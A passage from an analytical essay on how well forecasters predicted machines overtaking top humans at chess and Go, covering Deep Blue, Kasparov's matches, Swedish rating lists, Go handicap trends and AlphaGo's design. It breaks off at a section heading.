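Experiments in which a program plays itself may also overstate how much search depth helps against people. Both copies evaluate positions in the same way, with the same errors, so they differ only in search depth. A human opponent may lose to a deeper search in some positions and exploit the program's errors in others. Faster machines plainly did better against people too, so only the size of the effect is in doubt.

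The gain per ply also depends on the program. Hans Berliner's team at Carnegie Mellon compared Hitech with Lotech, a version with much of its chess knowledge removed. They played both programs at six search depths against one another, 1,056 games in all, and found an average gain of 195 points per ply for Hitech and 232 for Lotech. Heinz points out that with 16 games per match these figures are not statistically reliable. Guid and Bratko later supported the general point by testing three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. They found that the decline in the benefit of deeper search depended on the kind of position and on how well the program evaluated it.

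Even if the difference between Hitech and Lotech is real, it amounts to only about 115 points over 3.1 plies, less than half the overshoot. Berliner's team had ruled out championship play by deeper search without more knowledge, and warned in the same paper that projections had "time and again been found to overestimate the actual gain". Murray Campbell co-wrote both that paper and the *Scientific American* article, which appeared in the same year and made the opposite forecast.

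Deep Blue cannot settle that disagreement, because its builders improved its knowledge as well as its speed. Hsu reports that they put chess knowledge ahead of speed when they designed the chip. They could have made the system two to four times faster with more work on the software, but put the effort into knowledge instead. Some of the 360 points that Deep Blue apparently gained over Deep Thought must therefore have come from the added knowledge, so speed alone probably added less than 115 points per ply.

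The builders chose this course because strong players exploited their machines' weaknesses. Levy beat Cray Blitz 4–0 in 1984, although Hsu considered the two comparable in strength. Deep Blue's first match against Kasparov, in 1996, was level after four games, but Kasparov then found its weak points and won the last two. Hsu wrote in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* that Deep Thought was a grandmaster in tournaments but not in matches.

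Preparation alone could account for most of the overshoot. If it was worth 200 points to Kasparov in 1997, as the builders had guessed for 1989, his disadvantage falls from about 320 points to 120. Deep Blue's expected score is then 67%, or four points out of six, which is half a point more than it got. If diminishing returns and preparation both had their full effect, Kasparov should have won comfortably, unless Deep Blue's added knowledge offset them. One six-game match is too little evidence to separate these effects.

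### When would the hardware be ready?

The *Scientific American* forecast was also wrong about when the hardware would be ready. The team expected the new machine to play its first game in 1992, but Deep Blue debuted in 1996. Hsu had designed the earlier chip, which only generated moves, in about six months. The new chip, which also evaluated positions and controlled part of the search, took more than three years.

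The 1997 machine had 480 chips, about half the number planned in 1990. They could in theory examine about a billion positions a second, but they sustained only a fifth of that. The original 3,400 exceeded the match result by 440 points. The shortfall in speed accounts for about 180 of those points, and the remaining 260 come from overestimating how strong a machine would be at a given speed.

Both mistakes made the date too early. By the rule, a machine could reach 2,900 by searching only 1.5 plies deeper than Deep Thought, which would require about 11 million positions a second. The team's later estimate, which allowed for Kasparov's preparation, was 150 million, almost 14 times as many. An analyst in 1990 could have made either estimate, since the later one was based on the 1989 match.

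The analyst could have dated these speeds without relying on the builders' schedule by extrapolating search speed. Hitech examined about 120,000 positions a second in 1986, and Deep Thought reached 750,000 in August 1988, so speed doubled about every ten months. But Deep Thought was no faster in mid-1990, and measuring from 1986 to then gives a doubling time of 18 months.

| Speed needed (positions a second) | Doubling every 10 months, from August 1988 | Doubling every 18 months, from mid-1990 |
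|---|---|---|
| 11 million | late 1991 | mid-1996 |
| 150 million | late 1994 | early 2002 |

These dates span about ten years, while the rating trend, with both players on the same scale, gave dates from mid-1996 to mid-2000. Search speed was therefore a worse guide to the date than the calendar. A forecaster who used it had to estimate both the speed required and how fast speed would grow, and a modest change in either estimate moved the date by years. The rating trend already reflected the usual delays in building machines and any chess knowledge that programmers had added.

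Search speed was more useful for explaining why progress should continue. The builders knew that much faster hardware was coming and had evidence that speed had helped so far. That was good reason to reject a date like Levy's 2014, though it did not justify 1992.

### Comparing the machine with a brain

*Agony to ecstasy* (Moravec, 1998), a commentary on Moravec's graph of chess ratings, covers the whole rise from 1956 to 1997. The number of move sequences that machines could explore grew about ten-millionfold in that time. At a factor of six per ply, that growth adds nine plies, or 1,800 points by the rule, and the ratings on the graph rose by about 1,900. Moravec also credits better ideas and stored openings and endings, so the close match does not show that speed alone caused the rise. A rule can also fit forty years of progress and still overestimate the gain from the last few plies.

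Moravec then compared chess machines with the human brain, using a scale he had extrapolated from the retina. He estimated that the machines reached champion level with about 3% of human processing power. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with 3% efficiency, and took the result as support for his scale.

This interpretation was made after the match and could not have predicted its date, because nothing in the comparison singled out 3% beforehand. If Deep Blue had won with 1% or 20% of human power, the same argument would have worked with a different efficiency. A forecaster who assumed that winning required full equality with human power would have expected to need a machine about 33 times as powerful, or five more doublings. At one doubling every 12 to 18 months, that forecaster would have predicted a win between 2002 and late 2004.

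The percentage is also imprecise, because Deep Blue's special-purpose chips did not run ordinary computer instructions. In 1995 Hsu and colleagues assumed that a general-purpose computer would need 2,000 to 3,000 instructions to examine one position as their chip did. For the revised chip of 1997, Hsu put the number at up to 40,000. Moravec's comparison still shows that a machine could reach champion level at chess with far less computing power than he attributed to a whole brain, even if the true figure was several times higher or lower than 3%.

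## Did the 1997 match mark the crossing the ratings had dated?

The dates that Levy and Kurzweil got from chess ratings, 1994 and 1998, are close to May 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. But six games are weak evidence of who is stronger. By other standards, the best machine overtook the best human some time between 2004 and 2006.

### Two matches in fifteen months

Kasparov and Deep Blue first played in Philadelphia in February 1996. Deep Blue won the opening game, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion under tournament conditions. Kasparov then worked out the machine's weaknesses, won three of the next five games and drew the other two, winning the match 4–2. Schaeffer and Plaat write in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that most observers thought his lead would have kept growing if the match had gone on.

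IBM's team rebuilt the chess chip before the rematch and doubled the machine's speed. Sadler reports in *Deep Blue rediscovered* that they also expanded its evaluation of positions from 6,400 features to 8,000. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked full time from August 1996 to test the machine and improve its chess knowledge, and several other grandmasters played against it. IBM kept these preparations secret, which left Kasparov little to study. Even so, most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six. His rating had just reached 2,820, his highest so far.

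Kasparov won the first game of the rematch, lost the second and drew the next three. In the sixth he made a well-known opening mistake on his seventh move and resigned after 19 moves, so Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½. The result could easily have been different. Analysts on the internet soon discovered that Kasparov could have drawn the second game from the position in which he resigned, and that draw would have made the match 3–3. Deep Blue could also have drawn the game it lost.

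Kasparov objected to the conditions. IBM was his opponent, the sponsor and the organiser, and it did not give him the printouts of the machine's calculations that he asked for. He also hinted that people had intervened in the second game. Chabris reports in *Brave New Chess World* that the appeals committee and almost all independent observers rejected that suggestion. Kasparov conceded that he had accepted the conditions, and Schaeffer and Plaat note that IBM's double role had not bothered him in 1996, when he won. He asked for a new match of ten games under an independent organiser, but IBM retired the machine.

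### How often does the weaker player win?

A simple model shows how loosely a match result tracks strength. Treat each game as two half-points that the players contest independently, and let p be the machine's expected score under the Elo formula. A six-game match then has twelve half-points, and the machine needs at least seven to win:

P(win) = Σ C(12, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(12 − k), for k from 7 to 12

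C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k half-points out of twelve.

| Machine's rating compared with the champion's | Expected score per game | Machine wins match | Match ends level | Champion wins match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lower | 24% | 1% | 3% | 95% |
| 100 lower | 36% | 10% | 14% | 76% |
| 50 lower | 43% | 21% | 20% | 59% |
| Equal | 50% | 39% | 23% | 39% |
| 100 higher | 64% | 76% | 14% | 10% |

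A machine equal to Kasparov would win a match against him about four times as often as one rated 100 points lower. Deep Blue's narrow win is weaker evidence than that ratio suggests, because an equal machine would score exactly 3½ points in 19% of matches, a machine 100 points weaker in 7% and a machine 100 points stronger in 21%. The match was therefore moderate evidence that Deep Blue was not much weaker than Kasparov, but almost no evidence on whether it was equal or stronger.

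The model assumes that ratings from different sources are comparable, that the expected score stays the same throughout the match, and that one game does not affect the next. It also sets the draw rate for equal players at half, close to the five draws in twelve games that Kasparov and Deep Blue played. If 60% of games ended in draws, an equal machine would win 37% of matches and a machine rated 100 points lower would win only 5%.

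The assumption that the games were independent is doubtful. In 1996 Kasparov learned from each game. In 1997 he said that the second game had left a scar in his memory and spoiled his concentration. Sonas (2003), in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, found that computers generally scored better against people as a match went on. He saw no such effect in tournaments and thought fatigue was the most likely cause. If he was right, a machine can win a match while its rating is still somewhat below the champion's.

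Repeated matches also make an early milestone more likely, because the first win counts even if the program loses later matches. Suppose a program starts 135 rating points behind the champion, gains 45 points a year and plays one six-game match each year. Its rating equals the champion's after three years. In the three matches before then, its chances of winning are 5%, 12% and 23%, so there is a 35% chance that it wins at least one and reaches the milestone before the crossing date. Long gaps between matches can delay the milestone, because a program that overtakes the champion during a gap cannot show it until the next match. Kasparov and the machine's builders waited more than six years between their short match of 1989 and the one in Philadelphia.

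### Years of level matches

Specialists did not treat the 1997 result as proof that Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov. Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his opportunities, and that Deep Blue still had to show it could beat other leading grandmasters. Levy (1997), in *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess*, placed Deep Blue among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand.

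Ratings based on the quality of the moves don't answer the question either. Regan's put Deep Blue at 2,915 in the match it lost and 2,850 in the match it won. Kasparov's figures were 2,610 and 2,585, far below his real rating. The margins of error, at two standard errors, range from 190 to 260 points, which is too wide to show whether the machine improved between the matches, or even that it played better than Kasparov in either.

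Three later matches were drawn. In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title two years earlier, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz. FIDE's *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3* (2003) reports that Kasparov drew with Deep Junior early that year. He drew 2–2 with another version of Fritz later in 2003. Together the programs scored nine points out of eighteen. If half of such games end in draws, the standard error of that result is about 60 rating points.

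If machines had reached the champions' level in 1997 and kept gaining 45 points a year, they would have led by about 240 points in late 2002. They did not, probably because Deep Blue had no direct successor. It had used hundreds of special-purpose chips, whereas the machines of 2002 and 2003 were commercial programs on much more ordinary computers. Their results show when such programs reached the champions' level, which could be several years after the best machine of any kind did.

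Sonas measured progress in these years with a larger sample of games between people and top computers. The computers' performance rating was 2,444 for 1995–1997, 2,647 for 1998–2000 and 2,709 for 2001–2003. The average gain was 44 points a year, almost exactly the old rate, but most of the gain came in the first half of the period. Projected from the last figure, the computers' rating would reach Kasparov's record of 2,851 in 2004 at the faster rate of the first half, in late 2005 at the average rate and in 2009 at the slower rate of the second half.

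Sonas gave most weight to the slowdown. Grandmasters rated 2,550 or more were doing as well against computers as they had five years earlier, and he saw no compelling evidence that machines would soon pull ahead. He thought the best humans might pull ahead again if they improved their play against computers.

That prospect faded within two years. In October 2004 the special-purpose machine Hydra and a version of Fritz running on a laptop each scored 3½ out of 4 against leading grandmasters in Bilbao. IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* described Bilbao as the turning of the tide. In June 2005 Hydra beat Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, by 5½ to ½. In the half-point model, a player equal to Adams would score 5½ or better against him about 0.3% of the time, and a player rated 100 points above him about 4% of the time. Hydra's win is therefore much stronger evidence than the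 1997 match that a machine had passed the best humans, although Adams was not the champion. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2.

### The Swedish list

AI Impacts' date of 2006 comes from the rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), whose members play programs against one another at home on standard hardware, allowing an average of three minutes a move. They usually play 20 games between each pair of programs and convert the results into Elo ratings. By the end of 1994, 132 testers had played more than 40,000 games, so the list measures differences between programs far more precisely than matches against people can.

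The list measures the gap between programs and people much less well, because the association had to set its general level from games against human players. It used 337 tournament games, played from 1987 to 1991 by much weaker machines. In 1995 the association still "firmly" believed that a program would earn about the same rating against Swedish players as it had on the list. In August 2000 its chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, acknowledged that the best programs did not do as well against people as their ratings implied, and lowered the whole list by 100 points. Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* records six earlier reductions between 1985 and 1989, totalling about 180 points, and no increases.

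Sonas explains why ratings from games between programs might drift upwards. A program that searches 17 moves deep covers everything a 15-move search does and more, so it has a large advantage over the shallower program. The extra depth helps less against a person, who does not look nearly that far ahead. Programmers can also play thousands of games against older programs to find gaps in their stored openings, while people learn how to play against computers.

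Such corrections can shift the crossing date by years. When Sonas wrote in November 2003, the top programs were rated above 2,800 on the list. Without the 100-point cut made in 2000, they would have been above 2,900 and past Kasparov's record, so the crossing would have come in 2003 or earlier. Sonas believed that the list had since drifted upwards again. If it was another 100 points too high in 2006, Rybka's rating should have been 2,802 instead of 2,902, which is 49 points short of the record. At Sonas's estimate of 70 points a year for the list, programs would have needed about eight more months to reach the record.

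Progress on the list was otherwise very regular. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020), which found no ten-year jump, compared the top rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 with a straight-line trend. The most notable departure was a jump equal to four years of progress in 2008, when the association moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz computer with 256 MB of memory to a 2.4 GHz machine with 2 GB. The average program on the list gained 120 points. Hardware explains only part of the jump, because a much stronger program, Rybka 3, appeared at the same time. Rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year* reports that the best program on a separate list, which had not changed its hardware, gained 87 points that year.

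A trend this steady is well suited to extrapolation, but it describes commercial programs on whatever computers the association's members had, and it doesn't include Deep Blue. If the association had adopted faster computers a few years sooner, the top rating would have passed the human record sooner, even with the same programs.

### How wrong were the forecasts?

In its February 2020 trend study, AI Impacts treats the 1997 match as the point at which chess machines became superhuman, but in its October 2020 article on the human range it uses 2006. The table compares the two rating-based forecasts with these dates and with the match results in between.

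| What counts as the crossing | Year | Forecast of 1994 | Forecast of 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine wins a match against the world champion | 1997 | 3 years early | 1 year late |
| Commercial programs draw matches with champions | 2002–2003 | 8–9 years early | 4–5 years early |
| Machines win heavily against leading grandmasters | 2004–2005 | 10–11 years early | 6–7 years early |
| The top Swedish-list rating passes the human record | 2006 | 12 years early | 8 years early |

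Levy's forecast of 1994 is too early by every standard. Kurzweil's forecast of 1998 is one year late for the match and up to eight years early by the other standards. The earliest row probably comes closest to what both men were forecasting, since they asked when the best machine would reach the champion's level, and in 1997 that machine was Deep Blue. The later rows partly reflect how long ordinary computers took to catch up with it. Still, the case for 1997 rests on a six-game match that could easily have been tied. The possible crossing dates span nine years, so chess can show that the ratings pointed to roughly the right decade, but not that either forecaster had the right year.

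## What did forecasters expect of computer Go before AlphaGo?

The best Go players held out against machines for almost two decades longer than the best chess players. AlphaGo first played a professional in October 2015, beating the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016. AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017. Google's January announcement, *AlphaGo* (2016), said that experts had expected to wait "at least another 10 years" for a computer to beat an elite professional. Some people had predicted much earlier dates, and for a while Go programs' playing record supported them.

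### From eleven stones to four

In the 1990s Go programs were too weak to play professionals on equal terms, so organisers gave them handicap stones. The Ing Foundation in Taiwan ran a yearly tournament until 2000 and offered the winning program a further prize if it beat strong young players at a set handicap. Nick Wedd's list of public games between people and programs, at computer-go.info, includes program wins at 17 stones in 1991 and at 11 stones in 1997. Programs lost all nine games at nine stones in 1998, 1999 and 2000.

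To compare such results, Wedd converts them to one scale. He counts an amateur grade as one stone and a professional grade as a third of a stone, which puts a 9-dan professional level with an amateur 9 dan. He values a handicap of n stones at n − ½. If 1 dan counts as 1, 1 kyu as 0 and 2 kyu as −1, a program that has an even chance against a player of grade g with n stones has a strength of

S = g − (n − ½)

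The 1997 winner, HandTalk, was 10½ stones weaker than the trainee professionals it faced, who were about amateur 6 dan. That put it at −4½ on the same scale, 13½ stones below a 9-dan professional. The handicap had fallen by one stone a year since 1991, a rate that would have closed the gap in 2011. By late 2000, after three years without progress, the average since 1991 had dropped to two-thirds of a stone a year, which moved the date to 2021. Two months after Deep Blue's match, the New York Times had published a much longer estimate, quoted in Wei's *Notch one more for computers*: "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go".

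From about 2000 to 2006, faster computers did little to improve Go programs. A Go position offers about 250 moves, according to Big Think, against fewer than 40 in chess, and nobody had a reliable formula for judging an unfinished game. Monte Carlo tree search, which spread after a 2006 paper by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, needs no such formula. The program plays thousands of partly random games from the current position to the end, where it can count the score. It stores the results in a tree of moves and plays more of the later games from the moves that have done best so far. Many processors can play these games at once, so programs could again benefit from extra computing power, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*.

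The table gives notable wins against professionals from Wedd's list and the strength that each implies on his scale.

| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap | Implied strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | 9 | 0.2 |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 7 | 0.8 |
| November 2010 | Zen | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 6 | 1.8 |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | 5 | 3.5 |
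| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 | 5.5 |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | 4 | 5.5 |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | 4 | 5.5 |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | 4 | 5.5 |

Go programs improved by more than five stones in under four years, then made no measurable gain in the next three. From 2013 to 2015, they played six games against 9-dan professionals with a four-stone handicap and won three. Crazy Stone lost to Cho in 2015 with a three-stone handicap.

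Grades on KGS, an internet server where people and programs play each other, followed a similar course. Zen's grade rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012, according to a blog post by Chris Ball reproduced in *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go* (Leitl, 2012). *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) put Zen's gain at "close to one dan per year".

Go players expected this to continue. In mid-2011, when programs had just reached 5 dan in fast games, the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011) included a poll on when one would hold 6 dan. Nineteen of 30 voters said within a year, and they were right. The next poll, in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), was about 7 dan. Twenty-two of 27 voters said within two years, and one participant wrote that even two years "would be a major slowdown in progress". Zen did not rise to 7 dan until January 2016,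 almost four years after the poll, and it held the rank only briefly. Nobody had voted for an answer between three and five years.

### How far was four stones from the champion?

Wedd warns that his data have many weaknesses. The "leading" program in a game may have been a grade or so weaker than the best at the time, and the hardware ranged from two-core laptops to supercomputers. People could also learn a program's faults. In 1995 HandTalk won two of three games with a 13-stone handicap against players new to it, which suggests a strength of 7 or 8 kyu. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur 5 kyu who had studied the program, gave it at least 17 stones and won, which suggests 21 or 22 kyu. He used the commercial version, which may have been weaker, but Wedd thinks the practice mattered more. Monte Carlo programs were harder to exploit because their play was partly random.

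KGS grades could also overstate a program's strength. Programs earned their highest grades in very fast games and were typically about one stone weaker with more time, according to yoyoma in *Computers reach 5d on KGS*. Zen reached 5 dan in fast games in June 2011 but not in slower ones until January 2012. The version that first reached 5 dan ran on six linked computers. Casual opponents on a server also have less reason to look for a program's weaknesses than a player with money at stake. John Tromp, an amateur of about 1 or 2 dan, had bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a match before 2011. In December 2010, when Zen already held 3 dan on KGS, he beat another leading program, Many Faces of Go, 4–0. Zen beat him 3–1 just over a year later.

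Games between programs could have served as a check, but the server that recorded them was closed from 2012 to 2015 (Yamashita, 2020, *CGOS max rating graph*). The slowdown therefore coincided with the years of poorest data. It was probably real, because it appears in both the handicap games and the KGS grades, but programs could have gained half a stone or more without anyone noticing.

Dan grades are least informative near the top. On Wedd's scale, all nine professional grades fit into less than three stones, and a program's results could easily imply strengths more than a stone apart. At a 2012 event, for example, the program Fuego beat an amateur 6 dan when given two stones, which implies a strength of at least about 4.5. It also lost heavily to a 9-dan professional who gave it six stones, which implies less than 3.5. Fuego's *Exhibition Games* lists both results.

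The top grade, 9-dan, also covers players of very different strength. Takemiya and Ishida held the same grade as Lee Sedol, but both were over 60 when they lost to programs with a four-stone handicap. In *Go has fallen to computer domination?*, a forum discussion from early 2016, Laskos estimated that the best thousand Go players span about 1,000 Elo points, compared with 450 in chess. A program as strong as a typical 9-dan professional could therefore still be hundreds of points behind the champion.

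A gap of a few stones was also a large difference in strength. One programmer's rule of thumb was that a program winning 63% of games was half a stone stronger than its opponent, which makes a stone worth about 185 Elo points. Laskos treated four stones as roughly 1,000 points for stronger programs, or 250 per stone. By these figures, the 3½-stone gap between the best programs and a 9-dan professional in 2012 was 650 to 875 points, whereas Deep Thought had been about 350 points behind Kasparov in 1990.

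### Five windows, five answers

Extrapolating the handicap record requires choosing a period and a finishing point. The backtest below draws a line between the first and last results in each period and gives the dates when it reaches 9 on Wedd's scale, the level of a 9-dan professional, and 10, the level of a champion. The one-stone difference between them is a guess. Wedd's list contains no full-board games from 2006 or 2007, so the earliest usable result is MoGo's win of August 2008.

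| Period | First and last results used | Stones gained a year | Reaches 9 | Reaches 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2011 | August 2008, August 2011 | 1.1 | 2016.5 | 2017.4 |
| 2011–2015 | August 2011, March 2015 | 0.55 | 2021.5 | 2023.4 |
| 2006–2015 | August 2008, March 2015 | 0.8 | 2019.5 | 2020.8 |
| 2006 to early 2012 | August 2008, March 2012 | 1.5 | 2014.6 | 2015.3 |
| 2012–2015 | March 2012, March 2015 | 0 | never | never |

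The trend line from 2006–2011 gives dates very close to AlphaGo's matches with Lee and Ke. A forecaster in 2015 who used the most recent four years of data would have predicted dates at least five years too late. The later data made the Go estimate worse, whereas in chess later data had usually improved the estimate because the rate of progress stayed nearly constant.

The good result from the first period also depends heavily on where the trend line starts and ends. In February 2009 MoGo won one of four games against a 9-dan professional at seven stones, which implies a strength of 2.5. Starting the line there instead of in August 2008 lowers the gain to 0.4 stones a year and moves the date for reaching a strength of 9 from 2016 to 2025. Extending the first period by seven months makes the date two years earlier, because it adds Zen's win over Takemiya.

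Projections from KGS grades also vary with the period used. Zen gained three grades between 2009 and 2011, and at that pace it would have gone from 4 dan to 9 dan by about 2014. But the best grade did not rise between March 2012 and the end of 2015. In 2015, a careful forecaster with all this evidence could have defended almost any date from the next few years to the late 2020s.

### The people who extended the line

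Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, made the most accurate known trend forecast. He extrapolated the progress of Go programs as of 2011 and expected them to surpass people in four years, according to Brundage's essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, republished the day before the Lee Sedol match. His predicted date of 2015 was about a year too early. Brundage doesn't give the rate of progress Yamashita used or the grade he counted as superhuman. If Yamashita started from the 5 dan that programs held in fast games on KGS and aimed for 9 dan, he assumed a gain of one grade a year. If he started from the handicap record, he would have had to assume a gain of about 1.4 stones a year to reach 9 dan by 2015.

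In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also put recent progress at about one dan a year, and wrote that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if that rate continued. He may therefore have differed from Yamashita mainly over how much programs still had to improve. In 2012 the best programs held 6 dan in fast games. Counting amateur 7 dan and then nine professional grades gives ten steps to the top, or ten years at one step a year, which fits Bostrom's estimate. On Wedd's scale the same gap is only three stones. By the time Bostrom's book appeared, however, programs had stopped gaining a grade a year.

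Bob Hearn, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, extrapolated computing power instead. After MoGo beat Kim in August 2008, one of its programmers said that doubling the computation gave a 63% win rate against the original version. Hearn, in *How long until a computer beats a pro*, a message he wrote shortly before a talk in February 2009, converted this into a date as follows:

- A 63% win rate is worth about half a stone, so a full stone requires two doublings, or four times the computation.
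- At one doubling every two years, this takes four years.
- Kim thought that giving MoGo eight stones would be hard, so an equal match was about eight stones away.
- Eight stones at four years each is 32 years, which means a machine as strong as Kim in about 2040.

Hearn distrusted the answer because ten years seemed more reasonable to him. He knew he had assumed no improvement in the Monte Carlo method, but thought such improvement might shorten the wait by only about a decade. Programs gained five stones by March 2012, which by his rule should have taken twenty years. They did so without more hardware, as Zen used 22 processor cores against Takemiya, compared with the 3,200 MoGo had used against Kim.

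His other assumption, that every doubling of computation would keep adding half a stone, was optimistic. Grace's study includes tests in which each doubling added fewer Elo points than the one before. The builders of Deep Blue had also based their forecast on computing power, and their date was too early. Hearn's was about 24 years too late, mainly because he assumed the software would barely change.

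### Where the missing decade came from

The claim that experts expected to wait another ten years probably goes back largely to Rémi Coulom, the author of Crazy Stone. In March 2014, his program beat Yoda with a four-stone handicap, and Alan Levinovitz, reporting for *Wired*, asked him when a machine would win without one. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom answered, adding that he did not like to make predictions.

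Retellings made Coulom's forecast sound firmer. Big Think, in an item that quotes Levinovitz, wrote that "Experts predict" computer dominance was "at least" ten years out, though Coulom was one programmer and had said "maybe". Google's announcement used almost the same words and named nobody, so the link to Coulom is likely but unproven. Brundage, who also traces the claim to Coulom, knew of no rigorous survey of experts on Go.

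Coulom's estimate of ten years was reasonable given what he knew. For two years the best programs had needed a four-stone handicap against 9-dan professionals, and he knew from his own work how hard further gains were. But ten years was also the usual answer however strong the programs were. Hearn thought ten years intuitively reasonable in early 2009, and a member of the Go forum guessed "maybe 10 years" in June 2011. Programs improved by about three stones between those two guesses and by about two more before Coulom made his.

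Other specialists were more optimistic. At a conference in early 2015, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, who had led work on a program that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling answered five years at most, which meant early 2020 at the latest. Around the same time, according to Alex Champandard, a gathering of game-AI experts agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. Brundage published both recollections after the Fan Hui result was known, so they are weaker evidence than a forecast written down beforehand.

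### A good date from a different method

In October 2007, when programs still could not beat good amateurs, Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief designer of Deep Blue's chips, published *Cracking Go* in IEEE Spectrum. Hsu (2007) believed that a world-champion-level machine "can be built within 10 years" using the same intensive search as Deep Blue. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie five months before those 10 years were up.

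His "gut feeling" was that searching a trillion positions a second, 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed, would be enough. With 250 moves in each Go position, each extra ply multiplies the work by √250, or about 16, when alpha-beta pruning is at its best. A machine searching a trillion positions a second could then look about 12 plies ahead in three minutes, roughly Deep Blue's normal depth in chess. Twelve plies might not help as much in Go, since the machine would still have to judge the positions at the end of each line. Communications of the ACM described alpha-beta search as far too slow for Go.

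No one reached the champion's level that way. AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks that had learned from recorded games and from playing against itself. Hsu therefore deserves credit for the date he forecast but not for his reasoning. He also wrote only that such a machine could be built, which is a weaker claim than saying that someone would build and demonstrate one.

The table compares the forecasts with the Lee Sedol match of March 2016, a program's first win over one of the world's best players. Several forecasters were predicting a slightly different event, so a difference of about a year means little.

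| Forecast | Basis | Date implied | Compared with March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 1997 | Judgment | 2097 or later | at least 81 years late |
| Hsu, 2007 | Search speed | by October 2017 | within the deadline |
| Hearn's calculation, 2008 | Computing power | 2040 | 24 years late |
| Hearn's intuition, 2009 | Judgment | 2019 | 3 years late |
| Yamashita, 2011 | Trend in strength | 2015 | 1 year early |
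| Bostrom, 2014 | Trend in grades | about 2024 | 8 years late |
| Coulom, 2014 | Judgment | about 2024 | 8 years late |
| Bowling, 2015 | Judgment | by early 2020 | within the deadline |

After the Fan Hui match, forecasters could now base their predictions on AlphaGo's own results. Even then, Laskos judged AlphaGo much weaker than Lee Sedol and preferred to bet on a win in 2017.

Yamashita's forecast was correct to within a year, although the trend he had extended did not continue. The programs whose progress he measured were still much weaker than the champion in 2015, and without AlphaGo his forecast would have failed. On 23 March 2016, eight days after the Lee Sedol match ended, Zen and Facebook's DarkForest each played the 9-dan professional Koichi Kobayashi in Tokyo, receiving three handicap stones. Zen won and DarkForest lost.

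## Was AlphaGo a break in the trend or the result of more resources?

From 2012 to 2015 the best Go programs stayed at about the same level, roughly 3½ stones below a 9-dan professional. AlphaGo was far ahead of them when it beat Fan Hui in October 2015, and it was stronger still when it beat Lee Sedol five months later. DeepMind had a new method, but it also had more staff and computers than other Go projects. It matters how much each contributed, because an outsider might have foreseen the spending but was much less likely to foresee how well the method would work.

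### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Earlier Monte Carlo programs relied on partly random games to judge which moves deserved attention and who was winning, but such games are a crude guide to both. AlphaGo used a neural network for each task. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights.

The policy network takes a board position and gives each possible move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong players, using about 30 million moves from recorded games, and then improved it by having it play against itself. The value network takes a position and estimates the chance of winning from there. The program combines the two in a tree search, repeating these steps until its time runs out:

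1. From the current position, follow moves that have scored well so far or that the policy network rates highly.
2. On reaching a new position, get the value network's estimate of it.
3. Play one quick game from there to the end, and average its result with the estimate.
4. Add that average to the record of every move on the path.

AlphaGo then plays the move it has explored most. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million.

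In DeepMind's 2016 paper in *Nature*, AlphaGo on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other programs, or 99.8%. That score corresponds to a lead of about 1,080 Elo points, but the estimate is imprecise, since one more loss would have cut it to 960. The handicap games are more informative. Google reported that AlphaGo won more than 75% of games in which it gave the other programs four free moves. If this four-stone handicap counts as 3½ stones, and a stone is worth 230 points, as in DeepMind's paper, the lead was at least 1,000 points.

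DeepMind also tested AlphaGo on different hardware, with two seconds a move. CPUs are general-purpose processors, and GPUs are graphics processors that run neural networks quickly. The last column is AlphaGo's rating minus 1,900, the approximate rating of Crazy Stone and Zen on DeepMind's chart.

| CPUs | GPUs | AlphaGo's rating | Lead over Crazy Stone and Zen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 | 280 |
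| 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 840 |
| 48 | 4 | 2,850 | 950 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 990 |
| 428 | 64 | 2,937 | 1,040 |
| 764 | 112 | 3,079 | 1,180 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 1,240 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 | 1,270 |

The first four rows are versions that ran on a single machine, and the rest are distributed versions, which ran on many. Fan Hui lost to the version with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs.

### The case for adjusting the trend

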